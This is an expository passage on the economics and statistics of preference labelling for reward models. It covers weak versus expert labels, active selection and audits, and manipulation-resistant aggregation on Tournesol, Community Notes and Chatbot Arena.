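Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022), in *Quantity vs Quality*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained a network to read handwritten digits from labels with random errors, combining repeated labels by majority vote but making no other allowance for mistakes. With 20% of the labels wrong, the network needed 28.4 million labels to reach 99% accuracy with one label per image, but only 5.5 million with three. Of the fixed numbers of labels per image they tried, the best increased with noise, from five at 40% noise to 15 at 80%, where the correct digit was still the most common label.

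The dataset has only 60,000 training images, so 5.5 million labels is about 90 per image, and nobody buys preference labels on that scale. Reaching 95% accuracy took about six labels per image, whether the network used them one at a time or in groups of three. New pairs of answers cost almost nothing to generate, so for preference data there is a strong case for labelling each pair only once, provided the training method allows for errors.

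Bertram and colleagues also found that starting with single labels and later moving to repeated, more reliable ones usually helped. A similar order works when the labels come from sources of different quality.

### Three budget regimes

Mallen and Belrose trained Llama-3 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, to judge whether answers to questions about science, everyday situations and short texts were right. The weak labels came from Qwen-1.5 0.5B, a model about a sixteenth of the size that had been trained on 8,000 correct labels. They trained the larger model on weak labels first and then on a separate batch of correct ones, ending each stage when results on held-back labels stopped improving.

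The researchers assumed that a correct label costs $1 and a weak one costs $0.10, then looked for the best mix at each budget. The last column below gives a rough calculation of what each mix contains.

| Budget | Best accuracy | Weak labels as a share of all labels | Approximate purchase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $17 | 60% | 100% | 170 weak |
| $65 | 70% | 100% | 650 weak |
| $257 | 77% | 90% | 1,220 weak, 135 correct |
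| $1,025 | 82% | 30% | 420 weak, 980 correct |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% | 4,100 correct |

In what Mallen and Belrose call the *quantity-dominant* regime, the buyer can't afford enough labels of any kind to finish training, and the model learns more from ten weak labels than from one correct label. In the *mixed* regime, the buyer can afford enough weak labels for the model to learn nearly all it can from them, so buying more adds little and correct labels become the better purchase. In the *quality-dominant* regime, the buyer can afford enough correct labels to finish training without any weak ones.

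The percentages in the table are shares of labels, not of money. With a budget of $257, nine in ten labels are weak, but about half the money goes to correct ones. At $1,025, the weak labels cost about $42, and it's doubtful whether they help. In a related comparison over five tasks, using only correct labels was already best at $1,024. The accuracies vary by two or three points between runs, so the boundaries are approximate.

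The price of weak labels matters a great deal for budgets in the middle of the range. If a weak label costs 50 cents instead of ten, the best accuracy for $257 with the same training method falls from 77% to 63%. If it costs one cent, which is closer to the hundredfold gap between the illustrative prices of crowd and expert comparisons, $17 buys the accuracy that costs $65 at ten cents per label. These budgets leave out the cost of creating the weak source. At a dollar each, the 8,000 correct labels used to train the small model would have cost $8,000, more than the largest budget in the table. Using crowd workers or ready-made AI judges avoids this cost.

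Adding two solved examples to each question raised accuracy by up to five points for the same money, and it hardly mattered whether the answers were right. The examples seem to have clarified the task rather than taught the model new facts. This suggests that much of the main experiment's budget went toward getting the model to use what it had already learned.

Larger models need fewer correct labels. Mallen and Belrose ran a second experiment on MMLU, a test of general and academic knowledge, with weak labels that were 70.2% accurate. Even 1,024 correct labels didn't reliably bring out Llama-3 8B's knowledge, but 256 brought out most of the 70-billion-parameter version's. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with ten correct labels, the fewest that OpenAI's training service accepted. The researchers found no budget small enough to make weak labels worthwhile for that model, although OpenAI's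 earlier training may have made the task unusually easy for it.

Models in 2026 are far stronger than earlier ones, so on questions they can already answer, a few dozen careful judgments may be more useful than thousands of cheap ones. There is less reason to expect this when the right judgment depends on something the model can't already know, such as the tastes of a particular group of users.

### Why a model can do better than its labels

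Weak labels were useful in these experiments partly because a model can become more accurate than the labels it learns from. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI named this *weak-to-strong generalization* in 2023. According to Mallen and Belrose, Burns's team trained strong models on weaker models' labels, which were often less than 90% accurate, and the strong models made fewer mistakes than the labels contained.

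A model trained on a large part of the internet can already tell many true answers from false ones. This makes the rule "choose the true answer" easier for it to learn than mistakes that follow no pattern, even if 30% of the labels break the rule.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, make this precise for a simplified kind of student, such as one that learns only a new final layer on top of a fixed model. They split the labels' squared error into a part that the student can represent, and so inherits, and a part that it filters out. In the main case they study,

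student's error = A + inherited error

improvement over the labels = filtered error − A

where A is the error the student would make even with perfect labels. Two sets of labels with the same squared error of 5 can leave the student with an error of 3 or of 6, depending on whether it can represent the larger part of their mistakes.

The formula implies that a reward model should inherit almost all of its annotators' bias towards length or a confident tone, because such biases are easy for the model to represent. In Mallen and Belrose's experiments, the weak labels came from a small model rather than from people. A small model probably makes many of its mistakes by misreading the question, and these may be hard for a larger model to imitate. The mistakes that hurried annotators make by favouring long answers are much easier to copy. If people had supplied the weak labels, the best mixes might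 have contained more correct labels, but the experiments didn't test this.

It is impossible to tell from unlabelled data alone which weak source is best for a given student. Li and Cai construct two situations in which two sources give exactly the same labels and produce exactly the same students. The student's squared error is 3 lower than the first source's in one situation and 1 higher in the other. The best weighting of the sources is 5 to 3 in one case and 3 to 5 in the other. A modest number of correct labels can identify the best source. The number needed depends on how many sources there are and how they differ, not on the size of the student, so a small trusted set may be enough to choose between a few AI judges.

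Later work has also found limits to what weak labels can do. Oh, Song and Yun (2025) prove in *From Linear to Nonlinear* that a simple network with plenty of data corrects its labels' mistakes early in training but can lose this benefit if training continues too long. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows that, under its assumptions, training on biased weak labels doesn't converge on the right answers, no matter how many labels are used. *Trust Functions* (2026) reports a persistent gap between models trained on labels from weak sources and models trained on correct labels, and warns that confidently wrong labels can make a model unstable on unfamiliar kinds of data.

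One approach is to use weak labels only where the strong model needs them. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) trains the strong model to predict whether it can answer a question correctly. If it predicts that it can, it learns from its own answer, and otherwise it learns from the weak label. *Trust Functions* instead uses a neural network's internal activity to predict which weak labels are right. Both methods need a good way to recognize mistakes, and so does anyone deciding which comparisons to send to an expert.

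### Choosing what experts should judge

*Uncertainty sampling* sends experts the items on which the current model is closest to 50:50. Mallen and Belrose tried it after training on weak labels. It raised accuracy from 77% to 79% with a budget of $257 but made no difference with larger budgets. It also required pausing halfway through training to wait for the experts.

A model can be uncertain because it hasn't learned enough or because people are evenly divided. Only in the first case will another label teach it much. A more refined method trains several reward models, or samples several plausible versions of one, and compares their predictions. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, use this measure:

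information gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals 1 bit for a 50:50 prediction and 0.47 bits for 90:10. If two reward models both give answer A a 50% chance, the gain is 1 − 1 = 0, and the choice may be a matter of taste. If one gives A 90% and the other gives it 10%, the average is also 50%, but the gain is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, because a label would show which model is wrong. Zhou and Biyik developed a way to generate the different versions of the reward model with less computation. They tested it on simulated control tasks, not on language models.

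For language models, the evidence that such selection saves labels is mixed. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared one selection method with random choice while training four models of up to 7 billion parameters. AI models, including GPT-5 in some runs, supplied the labels. The selection method gave no consistent improvement in win rates and made each round of training about 20 times slower. It did protect one small model, Gemma-2B, from occasional collapses in general abilities.

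If each label cost $200, the extra computing time would matter little, so the lack of improvement is the more serious finding. But Oh, Lee and colleagues tested only one method, which picks the requests where the model's answers vary most and then the pairs of answers it scores furthest apart. Such pairs may be easy to judge and teach little. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which also used an AI annotator and focused on choosing which answers to compare, reports equal or better results with as little as a sixth of the labels. Any selection method should have to outperform random choice.

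### RLTHF and the claim of 6% of the effort

A buyer can look for the cheap labels that are probably wrong, rather than the labels that would teach the model most. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft project, used GPT-4o to label every pair in a dataset and trained a reward model on those labels. It then sorted the pairs by how strongly the reward model agreed with GPT-4o. The reward model scored GPT-4o's chosen answer much higher than the other answer in the pairs at the top, and lower in the pairs at the bottom, which suggested that the bottom pairs' labels conflicted with the general pattern.

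The method keeps the labels at the top of the ranking, reverses those at the very bottom without human review, and has people label the pairs just above the very bottom. The next reward model trains on the top labels and several copies of each human label, leaving out the doubtful pairs in between. Each round produces a new ranking and new pairs for people to check. To get more use out of the human labels, the researchers ran this process on a random quarter of the data and used the final reward model to label the rest.

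RLTHF was tested on HH-RLHF and on TL;DR, a dataset of comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. The human labels amounted to 6% of the full HH-RLHF dataset and 7% of TL;DR.

| | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy with GPT-4o's labels | 74.7% | 78.8% |
| Accuracy with RLTHF | 89.6% | 88.0% |
| Win rate after DPO, GPT-4o's labels | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| Win rate after DPO, random pairs sent to people | 52.5% | 59.8% |
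| Win rate after DPO, RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Win rate after DPO, all human labels | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The win rates compare each trained model with the model before DPO, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge. Random checking helped little because it corrects few errors. If GPT-4o is wrong on a quarter of pairs, replacing a random 6% of its labels corrects only 1.5% of the dataset. In a separate test, accuracy barely changed after five rounds without any human labels, or after five rounds with human labels but without the extra copies and the removal of doubtful pairs.

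Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that RLTHF matches full human annotation with 6–7% of the human effort. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the researchers altered the human labels before the tests. They trained a reward model on all the original labels and reversed every label it contradicted, which was 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of TL;DR. They then treated the altered labels as correct and used them for the simulated human checks.

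After that step, every label they had processed agreed with a reward model. RLTHF then had to train one reward model to reproduce another's verdicts, which is easier than reproducing the judgments of people who make mistakes and have different tastes. The researchers reversed the labels because they thought many were wrong, and DPO did work better with the revised labels, winning 55.7% of the time on HH-RLHF compared with 51.0% with the original labels. But real annotators would have made some of those mistakes again, probably most often on the hard pairs that RLTHF sends them. Hard pairs also take longer to judge, so 6% of the labels could easily take more than 6% of the effort.

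The comparison with random checking is more convincing because both methods had the same revised labels. It suggests that a reward model's disagreement with an AI judge is a good sign of where the judge is wrong, at least when the right answers follow a pattern the reward model can learn.

### Routing between people and AI

A router decides for each item whether a person or an AI model should supply the label. *CoAct* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) uses one for mathematics and physics problems. The model answers each problem several times, and the method labels the solution with the most common final answer as preferred and the one with the least common answer as rejected. If most attempts agree, the method usually keeps the AI label. If they disagree, it sends the pair to an *oracle*, a source it assumes is always right.

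CoAct also reserves part of the oracle's time for problems on which the attempts agree. It picks the ones least similar to problems the model has already solved correctly, as measured by the distance between the model's internal representations of them. Xu, Parmar and colleagues reasoned that the model is most likely to make the same mistake repeatedly on unfamiliar problems, and that these mistakes would be particularly harmful because training would reinforce them.

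Four rounds of CoAct raised Llama3-8B's accuracy on a test of school mathematics from 23.5% to 43.6%. The best of four other selection methods reached 39.4%, and random selection reached 34.6%. On harder competition problems, CoAct was behind all four of those methods after the first round. CoAct also has the model write new problems to learn from, so better routing may not explain the whole lead.

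The paper includes a formula for when adding AI labels helps. With N_o correct labels and N_ai AI labels, of which a share ε is wrong at random, training on the correct labels alone leaves the model further from the best possible one by a factor of at least

√(1 + N_ai × (1 − 2ε)² / N_o)

With 1,000 correct labels and 10,000 AI labels that are wrong 20% of the time, the factor is 2.1. As before, each noisy label counts as (1 − 2ε)² of a clean one, but only if the errors are random. The formula doesn't apply when a model gives the same wrong answer eight times out of eight, because that error isn't random.

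Preference data also has no single final answer, so agreement is harder to check than in mathematics. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) used human labels to guide AI judges on ordinary preference pairs. Human annotators checked a small set under strict rules. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and have code run to see whether it worked. They could consult AI models but had to make the final decision themselves. AI judges labelled a larger set and were given similar human-labelled pairs as examples.

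The researchers trained a reward model on the AI labels and tested it on the human ones. For each human-labelled pair that the model got wrong, they looked for up to eight similar pairs to label next. For each pair it predicted correctly with probability p, they looked for 8 × (1 − p) similar pairs, rounded up, so a correct prediction at 90% led to only one more. After eight rounds they had about a million pairs. An automatic stage then filtered tens of millions more, for a final set of 26 million.

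An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on this set averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. In tests on the first round, filtering the data with AI judges alone improved the average score by 0.1 points. Filtering with people improved it by 2.3 points, and the way they worked mattered even more.

| What the annotators had | Reward model's average score |
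| --- | --- |
| No new human checks | 71.0 |
| Only the conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| Notes on the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| The notes, search engines, AI assistants and the full rules | 74.2 |

The same annotators worked under all three conditions, on sets of similar pairs. The 0.4-point gain from unaided judgments is too small to distinguish from differences between the sets, which were as large as 0.6 points. The gain from judgments made with time and tools was 3.2 points. This is some of the best direct evidence that careful judgments train better reward models than quick ones, although the study doesn't compare what the two kinds cost.

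Skywork's human stage compares the reward model's predictions with human labels, so it can find mistakes even when the model is confident. The automatic stage can accept an existing label without an AI judge checking it again if the best reward model gives the label more than a 50% chance of being right. It can therefore miss a bias that the original labeller and the reward model share. A separate reward model trained only on human labels provides another check, but it may share the bias too.

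### Choosing whom to ask

Buyers can also choose the annotator. In the model with trust coefficients, a label from annotator k tells us about the score difference d in proportion to

α_k² × P(A) × P(B)

where P(A) and P(B) are the chances that this annotator picks each answer. Take an expert with a coefficient of 1 who charges $50 per judgment and a crowd worker with a coefficient of 0.4 who charges 50 cents. On a close pair, the expert's label carries about six times as much information but costs 100 times as much, so the crowd worker gives about 16 times as much information per dollar.

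A less reliable annotator can even be more informative per label. If d is 4, the expert picks the better answer 98% of the time, so the expert's labels show which answer is better but little about how much better. The crowd worker picks the better answer 83% of the time, and the frequency of her errors helps in estimating the size of the gap. The formula gives 0.022 for her label and 0.018 for the expert's.

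Liu and colleagues' statistical review of RLHF describes methods that choose the pair and the annotator together, since a label's value depends on both. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) also accounts for each annotator's price, and estimates the annotators' coefficients instead of assuming them. Its practical example is vaccine testing. All of this relies on errors being random. If the crowd worker prefers long answers, her labels are cheap but measure the wrong quantity, and a program that maximizes information per dollar would keep buying them.

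### Confident mistakes and random audits

Uncertainty sampling and most routers send experts the items on which the cheap source is unsure. They miss its confident errors, which a systematic bias tends to produce. For example, an AI judge that favours long answers may be most confident when one answer is much longer than the other.

Suppose an AI judge labels 10,000 pairs. It assigns low confidence to 2,000 of the labels, and 35% of those are wrong, which makes 700 mistakes. It assigns high confidence to the other 8,000, and 10% of those are wrong, which makes 800. The high-confidence labels are much more accurate, but they contain more than half of the mistakes. Spending a budget of 1,000 expert judgments entirely on low-confidence pairs would correct about 350 labels and reveal none of the 800 mistakes among the high-confidence ones.

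The remedy is to send experts a random sample of the confident pairs too. If 100 of the 1,000 judgments go to this sample, experts will find about ten mistakes there and about 35 fewer among the unsure pairs. The buyer corrects fewer individual labels but learns that roughly 10% of the confident labels are wrong, give or take 6 points, and can check whether the ten mistakes have something in common. If eight of them favour the longer answer, the buyer can test for length bias and correct it across all 10,000 pairs.

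The results need weighting before they can be used to estimate the error rate of the whole dataset. In the example, experts overturn about 325 of the 1,000 labels they see, or 32.5%, but the judge's real error rate is 15%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) recommends using confidence only to sort items into groups, then auditing a random sample from each group and weighting the results by group size. Here that gives 0.2 × 35% + 0.8 × 10% = 15%. Assigning about 72% of the audits to *confident* pairs would give the most precise estimate of the overall error rate, because those pairs make up 80% of the dataset.

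A more flexible design gives each item its own chance of being audited. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes a method that predicts how likely each AI label is to be wrong, samples in proportion to that prediction and mixes in 10% uniform random sampling. If experts audit 500 of 10,000 items, the average chance is 5%, and the uniform part guarantees every item at least 0.5%. Each audited item is weighted by the inverse of its chance, so an item with a 0.5% chance counts as 200 items and one with a 5% chance counts as 20. Auditing only the 500 items with the lowest AI confidence would give the other 9,500 no chance of being audited, and weighting cannot correct for that.

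*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested whether random human audits remain reliable when the AI judges are bad. The simulations biased all the judges in the same direction, raised the correlation between their errors from about 0.16 to 0.82, and made every judge fail together on about 8% of items. The method's error guarantees held each time, even though it lets the user check the results at any point and stop early. The guarantees depend on the random choice of audits rather than the judges' accuracy, though better judges reduce the number of human labels needed.

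CoAct's search for unfamiliar problems should find more confident mistakes per expert hour than random audits, if it correctly assumes where those mistakes occur. It would miss a mistake that the model makes consistently on familiar problems. Random audits don't rely on such an assumption, but they need enough items to be informative. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), experts reviewed the 40 least confident pieces of information an AI model had extracted from clinical trial documents, plus 24 random ones from the rest. They upheld 35 of the 40 and all 24 random ones. Finding no errors in 24 random items is still compatible with an error rate of almost 12%. Ruling out an error rate above 1% would take about 300 randomly chosen items with no mistakes, which would cost about $65,000 at the illustrative $217 per expert comparison.

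## Combining judgments from open crowds that may be manipulated

Unlike paid labelers, whom the buyer chooses, contributors to an open platform decide for themselves whether to take part, and some want the result to be wrong. For example, a company may want its chatbot at the top of a public ranking, or a political group may want to hide a correction.

One person can open hundreds of accounts, which security researchers call a *Sybil attack*. A group of real people can agree to vote the same way. Contributors can also answer honestly until the system rates them as reliable, then lie about the few items they care about.

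These tactics defeat methods that estimate reliability from agreement, because those methods need a reliable majority and fake accounts can become the majority. A few accounts can also build up a record of accurate votes and then lie. In the Dawid–Skene method, a vote from an account that has been right 95% of the time multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by 19. Three such accounts multiply the odds by about 6,900, while ten honest contributors who are right 70% of the time multiply them by only about 4,800, so the three can overrule the ten.

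### Limiting one person's pull

Suppose five people score a video 6, 7, 7, 8 and 9. The mean is 7.4 and the median is 7. If a sixth person enters −1,000, the median stays at 7 but the mean falls to −160.5. That person could have moved the mean to any value by entering a different number.

A few votes can swing the median when opinion is divided. If two people give a video −5 and three give it 5, the median is 5. If two more accounts vote −5, the median becomes −5. When only one person has scored a video, the median is that person's score.

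A *bounded-influence* estimate limits how far anyone can move the result. One version chooses the score m that minimizes

m² / (2L) + sum of w_u × |m − x_u|

where x_u is contributor u's score and w_u is that contributor's voting right. Each contributor pulls m towards their own score with a force of w_u, however far away that score is. The first term acts like a spring that pulls m back to zero, and L sets how weak the spring is. Adding or removing a contributor with a voting right of 1 changes the result by at most L.

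With L = 0.1, the divided video starts at 0.1 × (3 − 2) = 0.1. The two extra accounts move it to −0.1, a change of 0.2, whereas the median changed by 10. The drawback is that honest ratings also have little effect until there are many of them. If ten people all give a video a 5, it scores only 1, and it needs 50 such ratings to reach 5.

### Tournesol and Solidago

Tournesol is an open platform, run by a Swiss association, on which people compare YouTube videos. Hoang, Faucon and colleagues (2021), in *Tournesol*, say it aims to build a large, secure collection of human judgments for training recommendation algorithms and, eventually, language models. Since September 2023, Tournesol has computed its scores with a six-step method that Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues (2024) describe in *Solidago*.

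The data are pairwise comparisons. A contributor picks two videos and sets a slider between −10 and 10 to show which one they would recommend more widely and by how much.

The first step gives each contributor a trust score from 0 to 1. People with an email address from an organization that is unlikely to hand out fake accounts, such as the World Health Organization, start with full trust. Everyone else needs someone to vouch for them. A contributor with trust T who vouches for n people passes each of them

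0.8 × T / (5 + n)

so a fully trusted person who vouches for one friend gives that friend 0.13. Vouching for 1,000 fake accounts gives each of them 0.0008, or 0.8 in total. The fake accounts can vouch for further accounts, but trust shrinks by at least a fifth at each step. The total that one fully trusted person can create this way is therefore at most 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + …, which adds up to 4, however many accounts they open.

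Tournesol's second step uses trust to set each contributor's voting rights on a video. To give newcomers some say, it lets contributors vote with more weight than their trust justifies, up to a combined excess of 2 plus 10% of the total trust of everyone who rated the video. If ten fully trusted people rated it publicly, the allowance is 3. Three people with no trust would then each get a full vote, while 1,000 fake accounts with no trust would get 0.003 votes each and could together move the score by at most 0.3. Private ratings count half because outsiders can't check them.

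In the third step, Solidago fits a separate set of scores for each contributor, using a version of the Bradley–Terry model that accepts slider positions as well as wins and losses. A score difference of 1 corresponds to an average slider position of about 3 out of 10, and a difference of 3 to about 6.7. An ordinary reward model pools everyone's comparisons, so someone who makes 1,000 of them counts 100 times as much as someone who makes ten. Solidago instead combines people's scores, and extra comparisons only make a contributor's own scores more certain.

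The fourth step puts the individual scores on a common scale. Suppose Ann compares excellent lectures only with each other, so they average 0 on her scale. Bob compares the same lectures with clickbait, so they average 2 on his. Averaging their scores would treat Ann as a harsh critic, although she may like the lectures as much as Bob does. Solidago estimates these differences in scale from videos that both people have scored, using up to 100 of the most active contributors with sufficient trust as the reference. Because people mostly choose good videos to compare, it also shifts the scale so that about 15% of rated videos score below zero, which is the score of an unrated video.

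The fifth step combines the scores using the bounded-influence formula with L = 0.1, but targets the 20th percentile instead of the median. Suppose 60 people give one video a 2 and 40 give it −2, while 100 people all give another video 0.3. The first video has the higher mean and median, but its 20th percentile is −2, so Tournesol ranks the second video above it. To target the 20th percentile, the formula must give scores below that percentile four times the weight of scores above it. The formula printed in the paper swaps these weights, but the text makes the intention clear. The last step maps the results to a range from −100 to 100 for display.

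By the time of the 2024 paper, over 10,000 users had made more than 190,000 comparisons of 35,000 videos. The average video had thus appeared in about 11 comparisons, so few that the method's pull toward zero would keep many scores close to it. The evidence that the method works comes from simulations in which dishonest users scored everything backwards. Tight limits on users' influence protected the scores when many users were dishonest, while looser limits gave more accurate scores when most were honest. The simulations assumed that everyone who started with full trust was honest, which favours the method. Nobody appears to have compared Tournesol's scores with careful expert judgments of the same videos.

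### What people click and what they would recommend

Tournesol's contributors judge which videos a site *should* recommend widely, whereas clicks reflect what people choose on impulse. A contributor who watches celebrity gossip every evening can still rank a lecture on vaccines above it. Contributors can also rate nine other qualities separately, including reliability and entertainment value, so they can rate a video as both enjoyable and misleading.

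Hoang and colleagues distinguished people's instinctive preferences from their *volitions*, meaning what they would prefer to prefer, and expected many Tournesol ratings not to reflect volitions. They recorded response times and slider movements, hoping to learn which ratings came from careful thought, but the 2024 paper still listed this analysis as future work. Tournesol's contributors are volunteers, and its founders expected young, technically minded men to be overrepresented. Without a correction for that, the scores reflect what this group would recommend to everyone else.

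### How Community Notes finds agreement across a divide

Community Notes lets users of the social network X attach corrections and context to misleading posts. Contributors write notes and rate one another's notes as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The platform, then called Twitter, first used a simple majority rule. It switched to the present method on 28 February 2022, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026).

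The method predicts each rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's quality + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The program finds the numbers that best fit all the ratings, without labels for who is on the left or the right. People who tend to like the same notes end up with viewpoint numbers of the same sign. X publishes a note if its quality term is at least 0.4 and its viewpoint term is between −0.5 and 0.5, subject to some further checks.

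For example, take raters for whom the overall average and leniency add up to 0.3, and whose viewpoints are either 0.8 or −0.8.

| | Broadly useful note | Partisan note |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Viewpoint | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Predicted rating from raters at 0.8 | 0.99 | 1.04 |
| Predicted rating from raters at −0.8 | 0.51 | −0.24 |
| Share of raters at 0.8 | 50% | 90% |
| Average predicted rating | 0.75 | 0.91 |

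The partisan note has the higher average because its supporters turned out to vote. The formula attributes most of that support to shared viewpoint, so X publishes only the other note. A hundred more supporters from the same side would change little.

This solves a problem with Dawid–Skene and trust coefficients, which treat a consistent minority as unreliable. Here, the viewpoint term absorbs disagreement between camps, so neither side loses influence. But the formula has only one viewpoint dimension, which X chose to avoid overfitting, according to *Two Fault Lines* (2026). Disagreements that don't follow the main divide can end up in the quality term, as can mistakes that both sides share. For example, if a confident tone impresses everyone, a confident note gets a high quality score. A true note can also look partisan if one side refuses to accept it.

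The fitting procedure also penalizes large values, and it penalizes quality five times as heavily as viewpoint. In Laprevotte's *Needs More Ratings* (2026), this works out as if every note began with about nine neutral ratings:

quality = average support per rating × k / (k + 9)

where k is the number of ratings, and support means what remains after subtracting the overall average, the rater's leniency and the viewpoint match. A note with average support of 0.6 needs 18 ratings to reach 0.4. At 0.5, it needs 36.

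The penalty makes it hard for a few friends to make a note qualify, but it also means that a mildly favourable rating can disqualify one. If a nineteenth rater gives the first note support of 0.2, its quality falls from 0.400 to 0.393 and it no longer qualifies.

### Accuracy, coverage and delay

The notes that X publishes seem to be mostly accurate. Laprevotte cites research in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate, and other studies in which small, politically balanced crowds matched professional fact-checkers. *Community Notes* (2025) says more cautiously that helpful notes tend to be accurate "in some domains", and that the algorithm can't correct for posts that nobody writes notes on.

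*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that X published only 8.3% of the notes written between January 2021 and January 2025, with an average delay of 26 hours. Meta, which adopted X's algorithm for Facebook, Instagram and Threads, published about 6%. In one study that Truong, Wu and colleagues cite, 74% of the misleading posts with accurate notes never showed those notes to users. Published notes reduced resharing by 45% to 62% in the research that Laprevotte reviews, but a post has usually received about 80% of its engagement by the time its note appears.

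Many unpublished notes should stay unpublished, so the low publication rate isn't proof of failure. Laprevotte has better evidence from about 530,000 waiting notes that had passed every main check except the quality threshold. A third of them had enough support per rating and needed only more ratings. Among those at least 180 days old, 69% had received no ratings after the third day.

Laprevotte proposes publishing a note when the evidence for it is at least as strong, on each of eight measures, as the evidence for several notes X has already published. The measures include support and opposition from each side, and an extra supportive rating can never count against a note. On 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026, this rule would have published 75% of the notes that X did, typically 0.9 hours sooner, plus 35,945 others. A sample of raters found these additional notes about as helpful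 as those that X published and the rule would not have. The rule takes X's past decisions as its standard, including any mistakes in them.

Truong and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated notes whose true quality they knew. When 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes, it left only 1.3% of the helpful ones unpublished. With ratings as sparse as they are on X, it left more than 40% unpublished under every condition they tried. When the notes were highly polarized, almost 80% of the published ones were unhelpful. That figure counts a note as unhelpful even if it falls just short of the threshold, so many of these errors may have been small.

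They then added raters who rated poor notes honestly but voted against good ones. X's filter, which removes people whose ratings often conflict with the final decisions, caught most of these raters while they were rare. Once they made up about 12% of all raters, they changed the final decisions, so their votes no longer conflicted with the outcome. The filter stopped working, and the simulated system published no helpful notes. A coordinated group of 5% to 20% could also suppress notes from one side. Real attackers would have to keep up this behaviour across a large part of the rater population, and X has added a second scoring model since late 2025, so the exact thresholds may not apply today.

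X publishes its code and data, which makes the system unusually easy to check. When *Request a Note* (2025) re-ran the algorithm, 99.7% of the results matched the real decisions.

### Public votes on chatbots

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a website where anyone can enter a request, read answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. A Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into a ranking. AI companies use the ranking to advertise their models, and Arena shares conversation data with companies that test unreleased models there, so dishonest votes could affect training as well as publicity. Castle's *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target* describes a betting market that will pay out according to which company leads Arena's text ranking on 31 December 2026, which gives people outside the industry a financial stake too.

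Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, found that removing a specific 0.003% of votes could change which model ranked first. That is one or two votes in a set of 50,000. This mainly means that the leading models were almost tied, and a ranking that showed them as tied would be less fragile. Rankings from MT-Bench, which used expert annotators and carefully written requests, were harder to change this way.

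Two studies from January 2025 simulated manipulation on offline copies of Arena's data. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that roughly a thousand dishonest votes could change the top positions if the site had no defences. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) found that hundreds of votes could raise a model's rank, and that the defences it tested didn't fully prevent this. The first team had told Arena about the vulnerability in August 2024 and worked with its developers on protection. Arena already limited how fast people could vote and looked for bots and malicious users, and it began adding logins and more bot checks. It said at the time that it knew of no real attempts to manipulate the rankings.

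*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), an audit covering two million votes, found that a few companies had distorted Arena's rankings by privately testing many versions of a model, 27 in one case, and publishing only the best result. If 27 versions were equally good and each score had a standard error of 6 points, the highest score would be about 12 points too high on average.

Arena replied that its rules had allowed private testing since March 2024 and that any company could do it. It estimated the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this would fade as new votes arrived. This answers the statistical problem well, because new votes don't share the chance errors of the old ones. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, still allows companies to test several versions, but marks the resulting scores as preliminary until enough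 people have voted on the public release.

Collecting new votes doesn't help when a company tests versions of a model to find the one voters like best, whether or not its answers are better. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 that it had customized to appeal to human voters and that differed from the model it released. Arena said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made the customization clearer. Arena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results, added the public version to the ranking and changed its rules.

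Arena also corrects for some biases of honest voters. In May 2026, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reported that in one new kind of vote, people favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias to its Bradley–Terry formula, much as AlpacaEval 2 adjusts for length. These corrections work because the biases are steady and measurable, whereas an attacker can change tactics once a correction is in place.

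### What protection costs

A limit on influence restricts the one person who has noticed a mistake as much as it restricts a liar. Suppose 30 fully trusted people on Tournesol confidently give a medical video a 2. Because the 20th percentile gives high scores a quarter of the pull of low ones, the video scores 0.1 × 30 × 0.25 = 0.75. A virologist then sees that the video's central claim is false. Whether she gives it −2 or −200, the score falls only to 0.65.

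Eight critics would bring it below zero, so aiming for a low percentile gives a minority of critics more influence than a median would, whether they are knowledgeable or hostile. Eight hostile but trusted accounts could suppress an accurate video despite 30 supporters. Rules that demand broad agreement make it harder to promote bad material but easier to suppress good material, a weakness that Truong and colleagues also found in Community Notes.

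One remedy is to give experts more votes, as Hoang and colleagues suggested in 2021 for subjects such as vaccination and climate change. If the virologist had eight votes, she could get the video rated badly by herself, but so could anyone who stole her account or faked her credentials. Somebody also has to decide who counts as an expert, and whoever decides becomes a new target for pressure. Honest newcomers are also at a disadvantage, because a thousand real people without trusted email addresses have no more combined influence than a thousand fake accounts.

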